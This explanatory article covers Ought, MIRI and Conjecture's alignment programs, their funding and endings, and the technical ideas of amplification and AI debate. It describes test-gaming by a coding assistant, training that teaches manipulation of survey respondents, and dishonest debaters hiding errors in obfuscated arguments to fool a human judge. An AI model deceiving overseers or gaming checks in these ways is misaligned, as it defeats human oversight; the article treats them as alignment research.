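# Unconventional alignment research programs that stalled, changed direction or closed

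## How small alignment groups are funded and how their programs end

AI alignment is the work of making an AI system reliably pursue what its developers or users intend. Between 2013 and 2026, three small organizations, Ought, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and Conjecture, tried approaches to alignment that most of the field did not pursue. Philanthropists and investors funded them for years, but none found a method that makes advanced AI safe. To judge what these attempts taught and whether they were worth funding, a reader needs to consider both the technical ideas and who paid, on what terms, and what it means for a research program to end. Here, a research program is a line of work that a group pursues over several years, based on one central technical bet.

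A system can be very capable and still badly aligned. If developers reward a programming assistant for passing tests, it may learn to write code that recognizes the tests and returns the expected answers, which nobody wanted. This is more worrying in systems more capable than people, because their users might not spot the shortcut. Some researchers treat part of the problem separately. In *2 Years*, Connor Leahy (2024), who ran Conjecture, used "control" for building a system that does exactly what people tell it and nothing more, and "alignment" for the harder task of building one that wants what people want. He wrote that Conjecture worked on control because nobody had a solution to alignment. The broader definition of alignment includes both.

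### Training, and what the three groups wanted instead

Developers do not write out a modern AI system's behavior line by line. They build a neural network, a large mathematical function whose output depends on billions of adjustable numbers called weights, and they let a computer find good values for those numbers. The weights start out random. The computer feeds in an example, such as a passage of text with the next word hidden, and compares the network's prediction with the right word. A formula turns the size of the error into a single number, the loss L. Calculus then gives, for each weight w, the rate at which the loss would change if that weight changed slightly, and the computer moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss:

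w(new) = w(old) − η × ∂L/∂w

Here η sets the step size. This procedure is gradient descent, and repeating it many times over enormous amounts of text produces a large language model. The model then goes through further rounds of training, where the signal comes from human ratings or automatic checks of whole answers.

Because the loss measures only outputs, networks with different weights can do equally well on the training examples while working differently inside, and some may behave quite differently in situations that training never covered. Developers can read every weight and still not know which kind of network they have. Most alignment researchers have accepted this way of building AI and tried to improve it with better human feedback, more thorough tests and studies of how the networks work inside. Ought, MIRI and Conjecture each looked for an alternative to it or a restraint on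 it.

Andreas Stuhlmüller, a former researcher at Stanford's Computation and Cognition lab, founded the nonprofit Ought to study how machine learning could help people think. Its central idea was factored cognition, which means answering a hard question by splitting it into small questions that separate workers answer with little context. Ought later built Elicit, a research assistant, on the principle that people should supervise the process of reasoning and not only the outcome. Ought considered this approach better for alignment in the long run.

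Eliezer Yudkowsky and Brian and Sabine Atkins founded MIRI in 2000 to bring about smarter-than-human AI as fast as possible, assuming that greater intelligence entails greater morality. Yudkowsky later decided that this assumption was completely wrong, and MIRI says it turned to alignment around 2003. From 2013 it concentrated on agent foundations, which is mathematical research into what it means for a reasoner to act, believe and plan well while being part of its world. From 2017 to 2020 it concentrated on engineering-heavy research that it largely kept private.

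Conjecture was a London company that Leahy, Sid Black and Gabriel Alfour started in 2022. Most of its early staff came from EleutherAI, a volunteer collective that built and released open language models. Its main project became cognitive emulation, a plan for building AI from bounded parts that reason in ways humans can follow. Conjecture's *Cognitive Emulation* contrasts this with a "default" path in which developers train one superintelligent model as a core brain, tune it for maximum generality and power, and let agents run freely on top of it. Conjecture proposed to train language models for specific, predictable tasks and use them sparingly, as components. Gradient descent would still produce these components, but no single network would do all the reasoning.

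How unusual these plans looked depended on the year. In 2013, when the alignment field barely existed, MIRI chose to study idealized reasoners mathematically, while machine learning researchers were getting their results from networks and data. Ought ran its 2018 and 2019 experiments with human participants in place of machines. Conjecture was arguing against general-purpose models when ChatGPT had just made them famous, but it had begun closer to the mainstream. LessWrong's *Conjecture (org)* lists scalable mechanistic interpretability (the attempt to explain at scale how a network computes its answers) among Conjecture's first research directions, along with new ways of thinking about language models and the history and philosophy of alignment.

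The groups also worked outside universities and the large AI companies, and the usual academic measures suited them poorly. When the grantmaker Open Philanthropy first funded Ought, it did not expect many academic publications and would have counted any as a bonus. MIRI went further in 2018 and made its research "nondisclosed by default", meaning that results stayed internal unless it decided to release them. Outsiders often had to rely on the researchers' own accounts of their progress, and funders sometimes knew little more.

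### Who pays

Open Philanthropy was the large foundation-style funder among those covered here. It began as a partnership between GiveWell, a charity evaluator, and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, and became independent in June 2017, according to GiveWell (2017). In November 2025 it changed its name to Coefficient Giving. It researches and recommends grants, and most of the money has come from Good Ventures, which had provided more than $4 billion across all causes by the time of the name change, according to Coefficient Giving (2025). It has supported AI safety since 2015, seven years before ChatGPT was released.

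For some causes, Coefficient Giving's staff can guide their work with a measurement, such as the level of lead in people's blood for work on lead poisoning. Nobody can measure the chance of a global catastrophe in a similar way, so for goals of that kind, including alignment, they rely on intermediate aims, qualitative comparison and ranking opportunities against one another. Whether an alignment grant looks good depends heavily on whom the funder asks.

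Smaller and newer funds pool money or draw on a single fortune, and they can disappear quickly. This affected QURI, a forecasting research group that did not work on alignment. The FTX Future Fund, financed by the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Sam Bankman-Fried, was interested in forecasting for a while, and Coefficient Giving later had a forecasting fund. When QURI moved into "maintenance mode", it wrote that both funds had closed fairly quickly and that most of the remaining funders in its circle had turned to other fields such as technical AI safety. QURI had mostly asked for much less than $1 million, a year at a time, and still found the money hard to raise.

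Individual donors matter more in a small field than the size of their grants suggests. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, made a grant to Ought alongside Open Philanthropy's first one. He was also a technical advisor to Open Philanthropy, which cited his excitement about Ought and its trust in his judgment as a reason for its own grant. A second donor is normally some independent evidence that a project is sound, but here both decisions rested partly on Christiano's opinion. He later sat on the independent board that approved the sale of Ought's intellectual property to Elicit. The board members had no conflicts of interest in the new company, and they had advice from nonprofit lawyers and an outside valuation (Ought, 2023).

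Conjecture raised venture capital from the start. According to the EA Forum, a discussion site of the effective altruism movement, its backers included Nat Friedman, Daniel Gross, Patrick and John Collison, Arthur Breitman, Andrej Karpathy and Bankman-Fried. Ought, as a nonprofit, had no shares to sell to investors. It had experimented with donations from the researchers who used its product, Elicit, and thought that more commercial spin-off products might follow. It eventually spun off Elicit itself as a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose, and kept an equity stake. Elicit raised $9 million in seed funding in 2023 and another $22 million in 2025 at a valuation of $100 million. By then, Elicit reported, more than 400,000 researchers used the product every month.

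Groups funded by investors need customers. By February 2024 Leahy was describing cognitive emulation both as a path to safe AI and as "the AI businesses actually want to buy". He promised systems that could repeat a task any number of times without error, gave no test results, and invited more enterprise partners to get in touch. This sales pitch is weak evidence about the method, but it shows how far the research program had merged with a product.

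### General support

A funder can give a group a grant for a specific project, with a plan and results that the group promises in advance, or general support for the whole organization. A group that stops believing in its idea has to ask the funder before it spends the rest of a project grant on something else, but with general support it can change its aim first and report the change later.

Open Philanthropy's first grant to Ought was for $525,000. Ought planned to hire up to four more people by 2020, including a web developer and a research engineer. It would start with conceptual research and prototypes, then move toward more empirical and applied work depending on what it found. Daniel Dewey, the program officer, planned to call Stuhlmüller once a year and review whatever Ought had published. His questions covered hiring, research, implementation and testing, whether other researchers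 were building on the work, and whether any significant plans had changed.

Open Philanthropy counted this flexibility in Ought's favor and thought Stuhlmüller was ready to notice problems and adjust. Its main influence over the group came from deciding whether to renew its funding. Dewey expected to lean strongly toward further support if Ought's research progress impressed him and the technical advisors, and he gave other measures of success less weight.

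Such terms are reasonable in research where nobody knows the right direction at the start, because a fixed plan would hold a group to what it believed when it knew least. The drawback is that the grant never clearly fails. Ought went from factored cognition to forecasting tools and then to a research assistant, and both changes could be covered in an annual conversation about progress without anyone having to declare that the original approach had failed.

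A charity with general support still faces legal limits on what it can do. When MIRI turned to policy in 2023, it found that its 501(c)(3) status, the American tax category for charities, somewhat limited the policy programs it could run, and it worked with organizations of other legal forms that had more freedom to advocate.

### Stalled, pivoted, wound down

A program has stalled when work continues without the hoped-for results, pivoted when the group moves to another aim, and wound down when the group ends the work or closes.

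MIRI moved its main effort to new research directions in 2017. In December 2020 Nate Soares, then its head, wrote that this push had "largely failed", meaning that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it at the center of their work. For the next two years MIRI supported both the newer research and agent foundations on a smaller scale, and did not try to enlarge the agent foundations team. In 2023 it put policy and communications ahead of research, and in 2024 it closed the agent foundations team.

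A research program can stop while its organization, or a successor, continues. Ought's factored-cognition experiments stopped, while the company that grew out of Ought found hundreds of thousands of users. Those users show demand for a tool that searches and summarizes scientific papers, but they are very little evidence about whether splitting up questions makes powerful AI safe. QURI remained as an organization after its activity ended, with a brand and a niche community but no staff.

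Conjecture grew from seven people to twenty in its first two years, after which Leahy admitted that most of what it had tried had not worked. By then it was "all in" on cognitive emulation. *A Roadmap for Cognitive Software and A Humanist Future of AI* (Leahy and Alfour, 2024) laid out plans for 2025 and beyond, but in March 2026 Leahy announced that Conjecture was closing. He became US director of ControlAI, a nonprofit that works to prevent human extinction from superintelligent AI.

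Coefficient Giving observes that unprofitable companies eventually run out of money, whereas charitable giving has no built-in mechanism that moves money toward more effective uses. A donor-funded program can therefore continue until its leaders lose faith in it or its funders decline to renew. At MIRI the leaders acted first, and they based the decision on how much hope they still had for the program. Admissions of failure like those of Soares and Leahy carry some weight, since both men had reasons to report success. Soares's is the more telling because he had no new plan to promote and said that MIRI was still looking for one, while Leahy made his in an essay that promoted the next plan.

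| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2013 | MIRI makes agent foundations its main research focus |
| 2015 | Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, begins to fund AI safety |
| 2017 | MIRI shifts its main effort to new, engineering-heavy research |
| June 2017 | Open Philanthropy becomes independent of GiveWell |
| 2018 | Open Philanthropy recommends its first grant to Ought, for general support |
| 2018 | MIRI makes its research nondisclosed by default |
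| 2018–2019 | Ought runs factored-cognition experiments with human participants |
| December 2020 | Soares writes that the research push MIRI began in 2017 has largely failed |
| March 2022 | Leahy, Black and Alfour found Conjecture |
| Late summer 2022 | First ideas for cognitive emulation take shape at Conjecture, by the account of Leahy |
| 2023 | MIRI puts policy and communications ahead of research |
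| September 2023 | Ought spins off Elicit and transfers most of its staff |
| September 2023 | Elicit announces $9 million in seed funding |
| February 2024 | Leahy commits Conjecture fully to cognitive emulation |
| 2024 | MIRI closes its agent foundations team |
| December 2024 | Leahy and Alfour publish Conjecture's roadmap for 2025 and beyond |
| February 2025 | Elicit raises $22 million at a $100 million valuation |
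| November 2025 | Open Philanthropy becomes Coefficient Giving |
| March 2026 | Leahy announces that Conjecture is drawing to a close |

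## Factored cognition and the case for splitting questions into parts

Training by human feedback works only if the people giving it can tell good answers from bad ones. Suppose a city asks an AI system to choose between two designs for a public transit network. No official can grade the choice right away, and waiting ten years to see how the network performs is far too slow for training. Rewarding something the city can measure now, such as reported satisfaction, risks producing a system that learns to manipulate the people surveyed. To get around this, Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018) proposed iterated amplification in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*. The method builds a training signal for hard questions out of answers to easier ones. It works only if factored cognition works, which Ought set out to test.

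### Amplification

One cycle of amplification goes as follows:

1. A person receives a question and splits it into smaller questions.
2. Several copies of the current model, acting as assistants, each answer one of them.
3. The person reads the answers and combines them into an answer to the original question.
4. Developers train the model to give, on its own, the answer that the person and the assistants reached together.
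5. The improved model becomes the assistant, and the cycle starts again.

At the start, the model answers at random and the person gets no useful help, so the model can only learn to copy what the person manages alone. Once the model answers simple questions well, the person can use it to answer slightly harder ones by splitting them into simple ones, and the model then learns to answer the harder questions itself. The person with the model's help should always do a little better than the model alone, so the model can keep learning from the person's answers. The model has no outside score to learn from, so it has to learn what makes a good answer from how the person weighs and combines the parts, including any value judgments. To save human time, a second model learns to imitate how the person splits questions and combines answers.

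Christiano and colleagues tried this on five toy problems. In one, the model received a table that sends each of 64 items to another item, and had to say where an item ends up after up to 63 moves. A short program took the place of the person. It split "32 moves from here" into "16 moves from here, then 16 more from wherever that leads". The model first learned to follow two or three moves, used that to learn four to seven, and continued up to the longest chains. On all five problems it learned almost as fast as a model trained on the correct answers, though it used about twice the computation per question. The program had to show only 6,000 to 24,000 steps of splitting and combining per problem, whereas ordinary training needed tens of millions of correct answers.

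The experiments showed that the training loop can be stable, which was not obvious because the model learns from a target that keeps changing. But a program did the splitting, and it was written for problems that split cleanly. Christiano and colleagues acknowledged that the experiments therefore do not show whether people can split messy real questions in the same way.

### A tree of 781 calls

Christiano had already described the ideal that amplification approximates, and named it HCH, for "Humans Consulting HCH". In HCH, a person can put questions to a machine that answers exactly as that same person would if they also had the machine. The person is then consulting a copy of themselves, who can consult further copies, and so on without end. Christiano thought this was the best precise definition available of a person's "enlightened judgment". He was unsure whether a system trained to approximate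 it could be as capable as one trained without the restriction, since a more guarded person makes the system safer but also weaker.

HCH is defined in terms of itself, so more than one machine may fit the definition, as a commenter on Christiano's *Humans Consulting HCH* (2018) pointed out. If everyone in the chain passes the question on and copies the reply, a machine that answers "42" to everything fits the definition. A tree of limited depth avoids the problem because the workers at the bottom have to answer without help.

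For example, the transit question could be split over four rounds, with each question divided into five sub-questions. In the first round, a worker might ask which design is more useful, which costs less, what could go wrong with each of the two, and how much extra money a given gain in usefulness is worth. The table follows the cost question down to the last round.

| Level | Calls | Example of a question at this level |
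|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | Which of the two transit designs is better? |
| 1 | 5 | Which design costs less in total? |
| 2 | 25 | Which design costs less to build? |
| 3 | 125 | What did comparable tunnels cost? |
| 4 | 625 | What did this particular tunnel cost per kilometer? |

The total is 1 + 5 + 25 + 125 + 625 = 781 calls. Workers then pass their answers back up the tree. One worker turns the costs of five tunnels into a likely range, and the worker above combines it with estimates for stations, track and trains. The next adds maintenance and disruption, and the worker at the top weighs cost against usefulness and risk. Nobody reads more than one question and five short answers. At ten minutes per call, the tree takes about 130 hours of work but can finish in under an hour if workers on the same level work at the same time.

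Amplification never has to run the whole tree. A model trained to imitate an unaided person replaces the bottom level, and each training cycle adds one level above it. After four cycles, if the imitation is good, a single model approximates all 781 calls, and each training question has required one call to the person and five to the model. The finished model may learn to reach its answers more efficiently, so it may not reason in the small, readable steps that produced its training data.

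### How errors add up

Every extra step is another place to go wrong. If a task takes 100 steps, each with a 98% chance of being right, and the result depends on all of them, the chance of success is

0.98^100 ≈ 0.13

Now give each step to three workers who cannot see each other's answers, and go with the majority. The majority is wrong only when at least two of the three are wrong, which happens with probability 3 × 0.02² × 0.98 + 0.02³ ≈ 0.0012. Each step then succeeds about 99.88% of the time, and

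0.9988^100 ≈ 0.89

Tripling the work raises the chance of success from 13% to 89%. If all 781 calls in the transit tree had to be right, single workers would succeed about once in seven million attempts, groups of three about 40% of the time and groups of five about 94%. Real trees often don't need every call to be right, since one wrong tunnel cost hardly changes an estimate based on five.

The calculation assumes that the workers err independently. Suppose that half of each worker's 2% error rate comes from a misconception that all three share. Voting does nothing about shared mistakes, and the chance of getting through 100 steps rises only to about 36%. Adding workers does not solve this. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) gives the general rule. If N workers are each right with probability p, and the average correlation between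 them is ρ, the variance of the share who are right is

p(1 − p)/N × (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

With ρ = 0 it shrinks toward zero as N grows, but with any fixed positive ρ it never falls below p(1 − p)ρ.

Language models often make the same mistakes. On questions about Colombian law, *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of the questions. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models also tend to agree more in their errors. Shared mistakes are a difficulty for amplification, because its assistants are copies of one model. But copies do not always fail together. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) cites a case in which voting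 over repeated answers from a single model raised its accuracy on school mathematics problems by 17.9 percentage points.

Voting also requires steps whose answers people can compare and check. Careful workers will converge on the one right answer to "What did this tunnel cost?", but "What should we investigate next?" may have dozens of good answers. Christiano gave the example of a question with 99 good answers and one bad one. If workers choose among them at random and cannot recognize each other's good answers, no voting scheme gets the error below 1%. Voting can work extremely well when steps have clear answers. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) had language models vote on each move of a Towers of Hanoi puzzle. The models made more than a million correct moves in a row, but the researchers had split the task into moves for them.

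### Do groups of people work this way?

In August 2022 John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, attacked the whole approach in a polemic he described as harsher than his considered view. He called HCH an infinite bureaucracy and argued that anyone who had worked at a company with more than a dozen people knew how badly people divide intellectual work. He also cited Ought's trials with human participants.

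Wentworth's main example was a business owner who needs a contract. The owner knows what the business needs and a lawyer knows the law, but neither knows both. Wentworth expected an owner who was also an expert in contracts to write a much better contract than the pair could. People have had strong financial reasons to solve this problem for centuries, yet he saw no good general solution. He granted that production lines and competitive markets divide work successfully. But a method for aligning AI would have to split nearly every problem it was applied to, and a single part that nobody could split might ruin the result.

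Defenders replied that the comparison with companies is misleading because employees want promotions and credit, while copies of one person or model can share a single goal. They added that copies are easy to make, and that once someone works out a good procedure for collaborating, every copy can use it, whereas a company has to train each new employee. Christiano and colleagues had made the related argument in 2018 that the collaboration did not have to be efficient. Even if ten copies together did only 10% better than one, they argued, the single model could still learn something from the group.

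Wentworth accepted the point about procedures, but wanted someone to test it on people first. The point about shared goals did not persuade him. He had worked at startups of about 20 people who mostly wanted the same thing, and they still had plenty of trouble coordinating. He also thought a large tree could go wrong even if nobody in it had bad intentions. Workers pass on the arguments they find compelling, so the arguments that reach the top have been selected many times for persuasiveness rather than truth.

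The disagreement is about why groups fail. If they fail mainly because members pursue their own interests, identical copies should do much better. If the main cause is that understanding is hard to pass on in small pieces, copies will have the same trouble as everyone else, and HCH makes it worse by giving each worker so little context. The 10% argument is right about a single cycle but is little help in predicting the result of many cycles. A 10% gain in every cycle soon compounds into a very large one, but if each gain is half the one before, the total never exceeds about 21%. Arguments from office life cannot settle which would happen.

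### Obfuscated arguments

A second objection came from people who wanted the approach to work. It concerned debate, which is closely related to amplification. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed that two AI systems take turns making short statements about a question, and that a human judge then decide which of them gave the most true and useful information. In a recursive debate, one side splits its claim into sub-claims, the other picks one to dispute, and they repeat this until a sub-claim is small enough for the judge to check. The judge sees only one path through the tree of sub-claims, and the hope is that if one side lies, the other will always choose the path that leads to the lie.

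*Debate update*, by Barnes and Christiano at OpenAI, described tests of debate with human debaters and judges, largely on physics questions. Dishonest debaters found many tricks, and the researchers changed the rules to stop them. For example, when debaters exploited ambiguous wording, the researchers let the opponent question a saved copy of the debater who had made the statement. The copy did not know how the debate had gone since then, so it could not reinterpret the statement to suit later arguments.

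They found no rule that stopped "obfuscated arguments", in which a dishonest debater could build a long argument containing a fatal error without either side knowing where it was. Their simplest example is RSA-2048, an enormous number set as a factoring challenge. Fast tests show that it is not prime but do not reveal its factors. The dishonest debater claims that it has no prime factor below some value X and none above X. The honest debater knows that one of these claims must be false, but cannot tell which without factoring the number. Whichever claim the honest debater disputes, the opponent splits it again in the same way. In a tree like the transit example, with one false answer among the 625 at the bottom, a debater who has to guess would find it once in 625 debates.

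Barnes and Christiano did not think this trick would fool a judge for long, because the honest side could explain that testing whether a number is prime is much easier than factoring it. They worried more about the physics debates, where a debater could repeatedly choose a sub-claim that would certainly sound reasonable and had about an even chance of being true even if the main claim was false. After enough repetitions, the debater was either defending something true or had collected several useful falsehoods. Honest arguments in these debates were also long and depended on many steps. A judge who checked individual steps would find all of them right in an honest argument and almost all of them right in an obfuscated one.

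Barnes and Christiano concluded that a judge could trust a large argument only if random checks would find a flaw, either because the argument is fairly small or because it would take many flaws to overturn it. They believed many important decisions lack such an argument. Experts often rely on concepts built up over years of experience, and spelling those out in steps a layperson can check may take far more work than reaching the answer did. The same limit applies to amplification, where the person at the top must also trust a tree too large to inspect. Unlike Wentworth's objection, this one holds even if splitting questions works well, because dishonest arguments can be split as easily as honest ones.

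### Prover-estimator debate

Brown-Cohen's *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2024) was an early fix that let an honest debater win with a realistic amount of computation. But the debaters had to write out their whole argument in a form that people could judge, which lost much of what splitting was meant to save. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, still listed a solution to obfuscated arguments among the things debate needed.

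*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) kept the splitting but changed the opponent's job. The prover, Alice, answers the question and splits her argument into sub-claims. The estimator, Bob, gives a probability that each sub-claim is true, and no longer has to find the false one. Alice picks a sub-claim and bets that Bob's probability is too high or too low, and the debate moves on to that sub-claim. In each round, Alice gains if Bob's new estimates contradict his previous one in the direction she predicted. In the last round, a human judgment replaces Bob's estimates.

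Suppose Alice hides one false statement among five and does not know which it is. Bob can give each a one-in-five chance of being false. Alice will probably pick a true one, where Bob is off by only 20 percentage points, and if she repeats the trick, his error shrinks to 4 points at most. She earns very little because she would have to know which statement is false to profit from Bob's uncertainty. Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that Bob, using somewhat more computation than Alice, can always find probabilities that she cannot, on average, tell from the truth.

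An honest Alice can count on winning only if she can answer every sub-claim correctly and her argument is stable. Stability is measured by a number, ρ, with higher values meaning less stability. If each sub-claim has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion changes with probability at most ρ × ε. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a drug that two-thirds of studies support. A quarter of the supporting studies would have to be wrong to overturn the majority, so ρ is 4. A chain of 100 steps that must all be right, like many mathematical proofs, has a ρ of 100. If Alice can find only unstable arguments for a claim, the protocol rejects the claim even if it is true. This makes the protocol less useful in such cases, but it still protects against false claims.

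Each split must also produce only a few sub-claims, because Bob's computation grows with 2^(3q), where q is the number of sub-claims. That factor is about 33,000 for five sub-claims and a billion for ten. The guarantee holds on average over many questions but can fail on any single one. The first preprint had an error in its main theorem, caused by how it defined stability. Three of the six authors listed on the current version, dated July 2026, found and fixed the error.

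Barnes admired the technical work in Brown-Cohen and Irving's announcement, *Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), but did not think it should change many minds about whether obfuscated arguments are a problem. She commented that the protocol did not solve the examples from her experiments. She had always seen the difficulty as telling large, fragile but honest arguments apart from dishonest ones, and the protocol rejects both. Her criticism seems right for the physics debates, where a few errors could invalidate an honest argument. For questions that rest on many separate pieces of evidence, the new protocol is a real advance in theory.

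*When Debate Fails* (Guan and Hou, 2026) describes the first attempt to train models with prover-estimator debate, using questions about long reading passages. The estimator's accuracy stayed around 60% with no clear improvement, and the prover barely changed its behavior. The prover's sub-claims often had little to do with the claims they were meant to support. Guan and Hou did not regard this as a refutation of the theory. Their models were small, with one to eight billion weights, their debates were shallow, and they never tested deliberately obfuscated arguments. Training failed at an earlier stage because the models could not yet split a claim into relevant parts.

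## Ought's experiments with human participants, 2018 to 2019

In 2018, machine learning systems could not reason about open-ended questions, so Ought tested factored cognition on people. If a group could match one well-informed person even though each member saw only a fragment of the problem, that would be some reason to expect that machines trained to imitate them could do the same.

In July 2018, Ought had two prototypes for splitting questions, the web application Mosaic and the command-line program Patchwork, but it had tried Mosaic only informally, with one person doing every part. It admitted that it should already have run simple trials with several people (Ought, 2018). In an earlier study of a related problem, Ought and researchers at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford had asked participants how likely various political statements and rough numerical estimates were to be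 true, then let them answer again after more time to think. The team tried to predict the slow answers from the quick ones, but the data were too flawed to be much use for this. Ought concluded that the study had taken a great deal of work, including about 400 hours of Stuhlmüller's time, and had produced little of scientific value.

### Reading comprehension in 90-second pieces

Ought ran its first group trials in Mosaic. According to its December 2018 progress update, it held seven one-hour online sessions over two months in late 2018, each with 7 to 10 participants from OpenAI, MIRI and similar organizations. In all but one session, they worked on reading comprehension questions from the SAT, an American college entrance exam. Each Mosaic workspace held one question, and a participant could answer it or write sub-questions for other people, usually within 90 seconds.

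One person needs 5 to 10 minutes for an SAT question of this kind. The groups needed at least one to two hours, so they finished only a few of the questions they attempted. Ought described factored cognition as "neither surprisingly easy nor surprisingly hard". It was confident that its participants could learn to solve such questions reliably with more practice and time, but the few questions they finished were little evidence for this.

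Some of the delay came from the rules. The 90-second limit made people frantic, and Ought came to prefer a limit on text, such as 400 characters in and out of each workspace. Participants also had no settled norms on matters such as whether to use all their time or hand some back. To speed up the work, Ought added "oracles", people with full background information and no time limit who directly answered the sub-questions that seemed least informative to split. This let the other participants work on the harder parts, but a solution would then depend on Ought having guessed correctly which parts were easy.

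### Programming in relay

Between September and November 2018, Ben Goldhaber ran a looser kind of trial for Ought. Volunteers worked on puzzles from Project Euler, a website of mathematical problems that usually require a short program. The first player read the problem, wrote notes and code for ten minutes, and left. The next player continued from those notes and code for another ten minutes, and so on until someone found the right answer, which the website could check. *Solving math problems by relay*, by Goldhaber and Evans, reports that the 103 volunteers started 40 problems, worked for about 48 hours in total and solved four.

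A success rate of one in ten makes the method look worse than the data justify, because many chains stopped before a single programmer would reliably have finished. The 48 hours average out to 72 minutes for each of the 40 problems, and Goldhaber and Evans estimated that one of their players working alone would need 20 to 90 minutes. They thought relay was probably less efficient than working alone, at least for inexperienced players, but they had not run a controlled comparison.

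The longest individual chain, on a problem named Pandigital Step Numbers, went through 41 players, or nearly seven hours of work. The players made substantial progress, but one line of code handled the first digit of a number incorrectly, and none of them fixed it. To find the error, a player had to understand both the problem and a fairly large program within a ten-minute turn. One volunteer recalled opening ten pages of notes with no clear next step and sometimes spending the whole turn reading. The same volunteer got furthest when an earlier player had left a task that required no knowledge of the larger problem, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers.

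Goldhaber later said that the experiment had not been particularly informative about factored cognition, because he could not tell whether the problems, the teams or the software were to blame. Relay also differed from factored cognition, which gives each worker an isolated piece of the problem. Relay players could see the original problem and everything their predecessors had left, so the experiment mostly tested how well people hand over unfinished work.

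### Judging answers instead of producing them

In March 2019 Ought stopped asking participants to produce answers piece by piece and asked them to judge answers that experts had already written. Ought's *What we do and why* (2019) gives several reasons for the change. Producing an answer to any interesting question took an enormous tree of sub-questions, and checking a solution is often easier than finding one, as with a Sudoku. If an expert or a machine can already write good answers, people don't need to rebuild them from small parts. Judgments are also useful for training because they show a system which of two answers is better, while a demonstration shows only one acceptable way to behave.

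The new trials were a game about music reviews from the magazine Pitchfork. A judge had to say what a reviewer thought of an album, but could read at most 650 characters, far less than the full review. Two experts had read the whole review, and one gave an honest answer while the other gave a plausible wrong one. The judge could ask up to six questions before choosing between them. The experts could not lie about what the review said or where a quotation appeared in it. Each question also received an honest and a malicious reply, and a different judge had to choose between those under the same limits. This continued until a judge decided without asking any more questions.

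By October 2019 more than 60 participants were working a total of over 150 hours a week. Ought reported that it had not yet shown that the method worked reliably, and gave no figure for how often the honest expert won. One game ran for over two months without reaching a decision. By then it had 42 sub-questions, and 22 people had completed 195 assignments on them. Ought then introduced a version in which the experts agreed to explore a single path through the tree of sub-questions and conceded the rest.

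Ought had also expected good questioning strategies to emerge as people competed, but most of the strategies they tried were specific to the game's rules or to music reviews. One of the more general ideas, from Christiano and William Saunders of Ought, was to ask both experts which procedure the judge should use to choose between them, and then to follow it. Ought did not consider any of the strategies sufficient on its own, and it decided to have its employees design strategies and test them one layer at a time.

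### Forty-nine claims about film reviews

Only the last experiment has detailed statistics. Ought's *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time* (2020) describes how an expert read a film review by Roger Ebert and wrote a claim about it that was either very likely true or very likely false. The expert then argued for the claim, whether true or false, using subclaims and short quotations. A second expert chose quotations to rebut the argument. Each judge saw one step and rated how likely it was to hold, and every step had at least four judges. A claim passed only if all its steps passed.

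A false claim about a film that China had banned shows how this could go wrong. The claim was that the reviewer was glad to see the film's political statement reach the world despite the ban. The expert supported it with four subclaims:

1. The reviewer emphasizes the film's political statements about Chinese history.
2. The reviewer emphasizes its criticism of Chinese Communism.
3. The reviewer describes its politically charged reception.
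4. The reviewer is excited that the film is spreading despite the ban.

Some judges checked a single subclaim against quotations from the review. Others saw the main claim with its four subclaims, had to assume that the subclaims were true, and rated how likely that made the main claim. This second group did not notice that none of the subclaims established that the reviewer was excited to see the film's politics spreading. The reviewer was excited about the spread of its artistic view of history. The second expert could not point this out, because rebuttals had to be quotations and no sentence in the review was about the flaw in the argument.

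Ought had usable data on 49 claims, 24 true and 25 false. As a baseline, it showed people the claims without evidence. Their median estimate was 50% for both true and false claims, so they had no useful prior knowledge. The table gives the results after Ought tuned the cut-offs for each kind of argument to accept as many true claims as possible while keeping more than 80% of accepted claims true.

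| What the judges received | Accepted claims that were true | True claims accepted | All claims classified correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| The claim alone | 100% | 8% | 55% |
| The claim and quotations | 82% | 36% | 65% |
| Subclaims and quotations, one step per judge | 91% | 42% | 69% |

With subclaims, judges accepted only one false claim but rejected 14 of the 24 true ones. The gain over quotations alone was about two claims in 49, too few to show that the extra layer helped. This matters because factored cognition is supposed to improve as trees get deeper. The tuned figures also overstate accuracy, because Ought chose the cut-offs after seeing the data. With a more ordinary setting, which ignored the lowest quarter of judgments and required at least 50% confidence, accuracy fell below 60%, with nine false claims accepted and twelve true ones rejected.

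Judges disagreed widely about the same step, but they shared a bias toward high ratings. The average rating was above 50% on most steps, even for false claims, and adding more judges would not have removed this bias. The best results came from a rule that relied almost entirely on the most skeptical judge of each step. This rule would be risky in a larger tree, where one overly skeptical judge at any step could cause a true claim to be rejected.

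Six of the twelve rejected true claims had evidence that was ambiguous or too indirect for a small tree. In one review, a long paragraph described the small cruelties a film's heroine endures. The paragraph as a whole made clear that the reviewer liked the film, but hardly any single sentence did. Ought hoped that larger trees would capture such cases. It also listed weaknesses in its design: its employees had written the claims and knew the experiment's purpose, many judges had seen more than one step of the same argument, and the instructions had changed slightly during the experiment.

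### Why the trials ended

Ought ended its factored evaluation experiments at the end of 2019 and went on to build Elicit, at first a forecasting tool. It gave no public reason at the time. The January 2020 write-up of the film-review experiments had pointed toward more trials, with arguments five layers deep and claims about whole collections of books. *Update on Ought's experiments on factored evaluation of arguments* (Evans, 2020) announced these results. In response, Wei Dai, a frequent writer on alignment, asked whether this was the final update. He found the experiments inconclusive and asked what had happened to the promised follow-ups and what that implied for alignment schemes based on factored cognition, but the thread contains no answer.

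During the trials, Ought described problems such as unfinished trees and disagreement among judges. It presented them as things to fix, though they would have been good reasons to stop.

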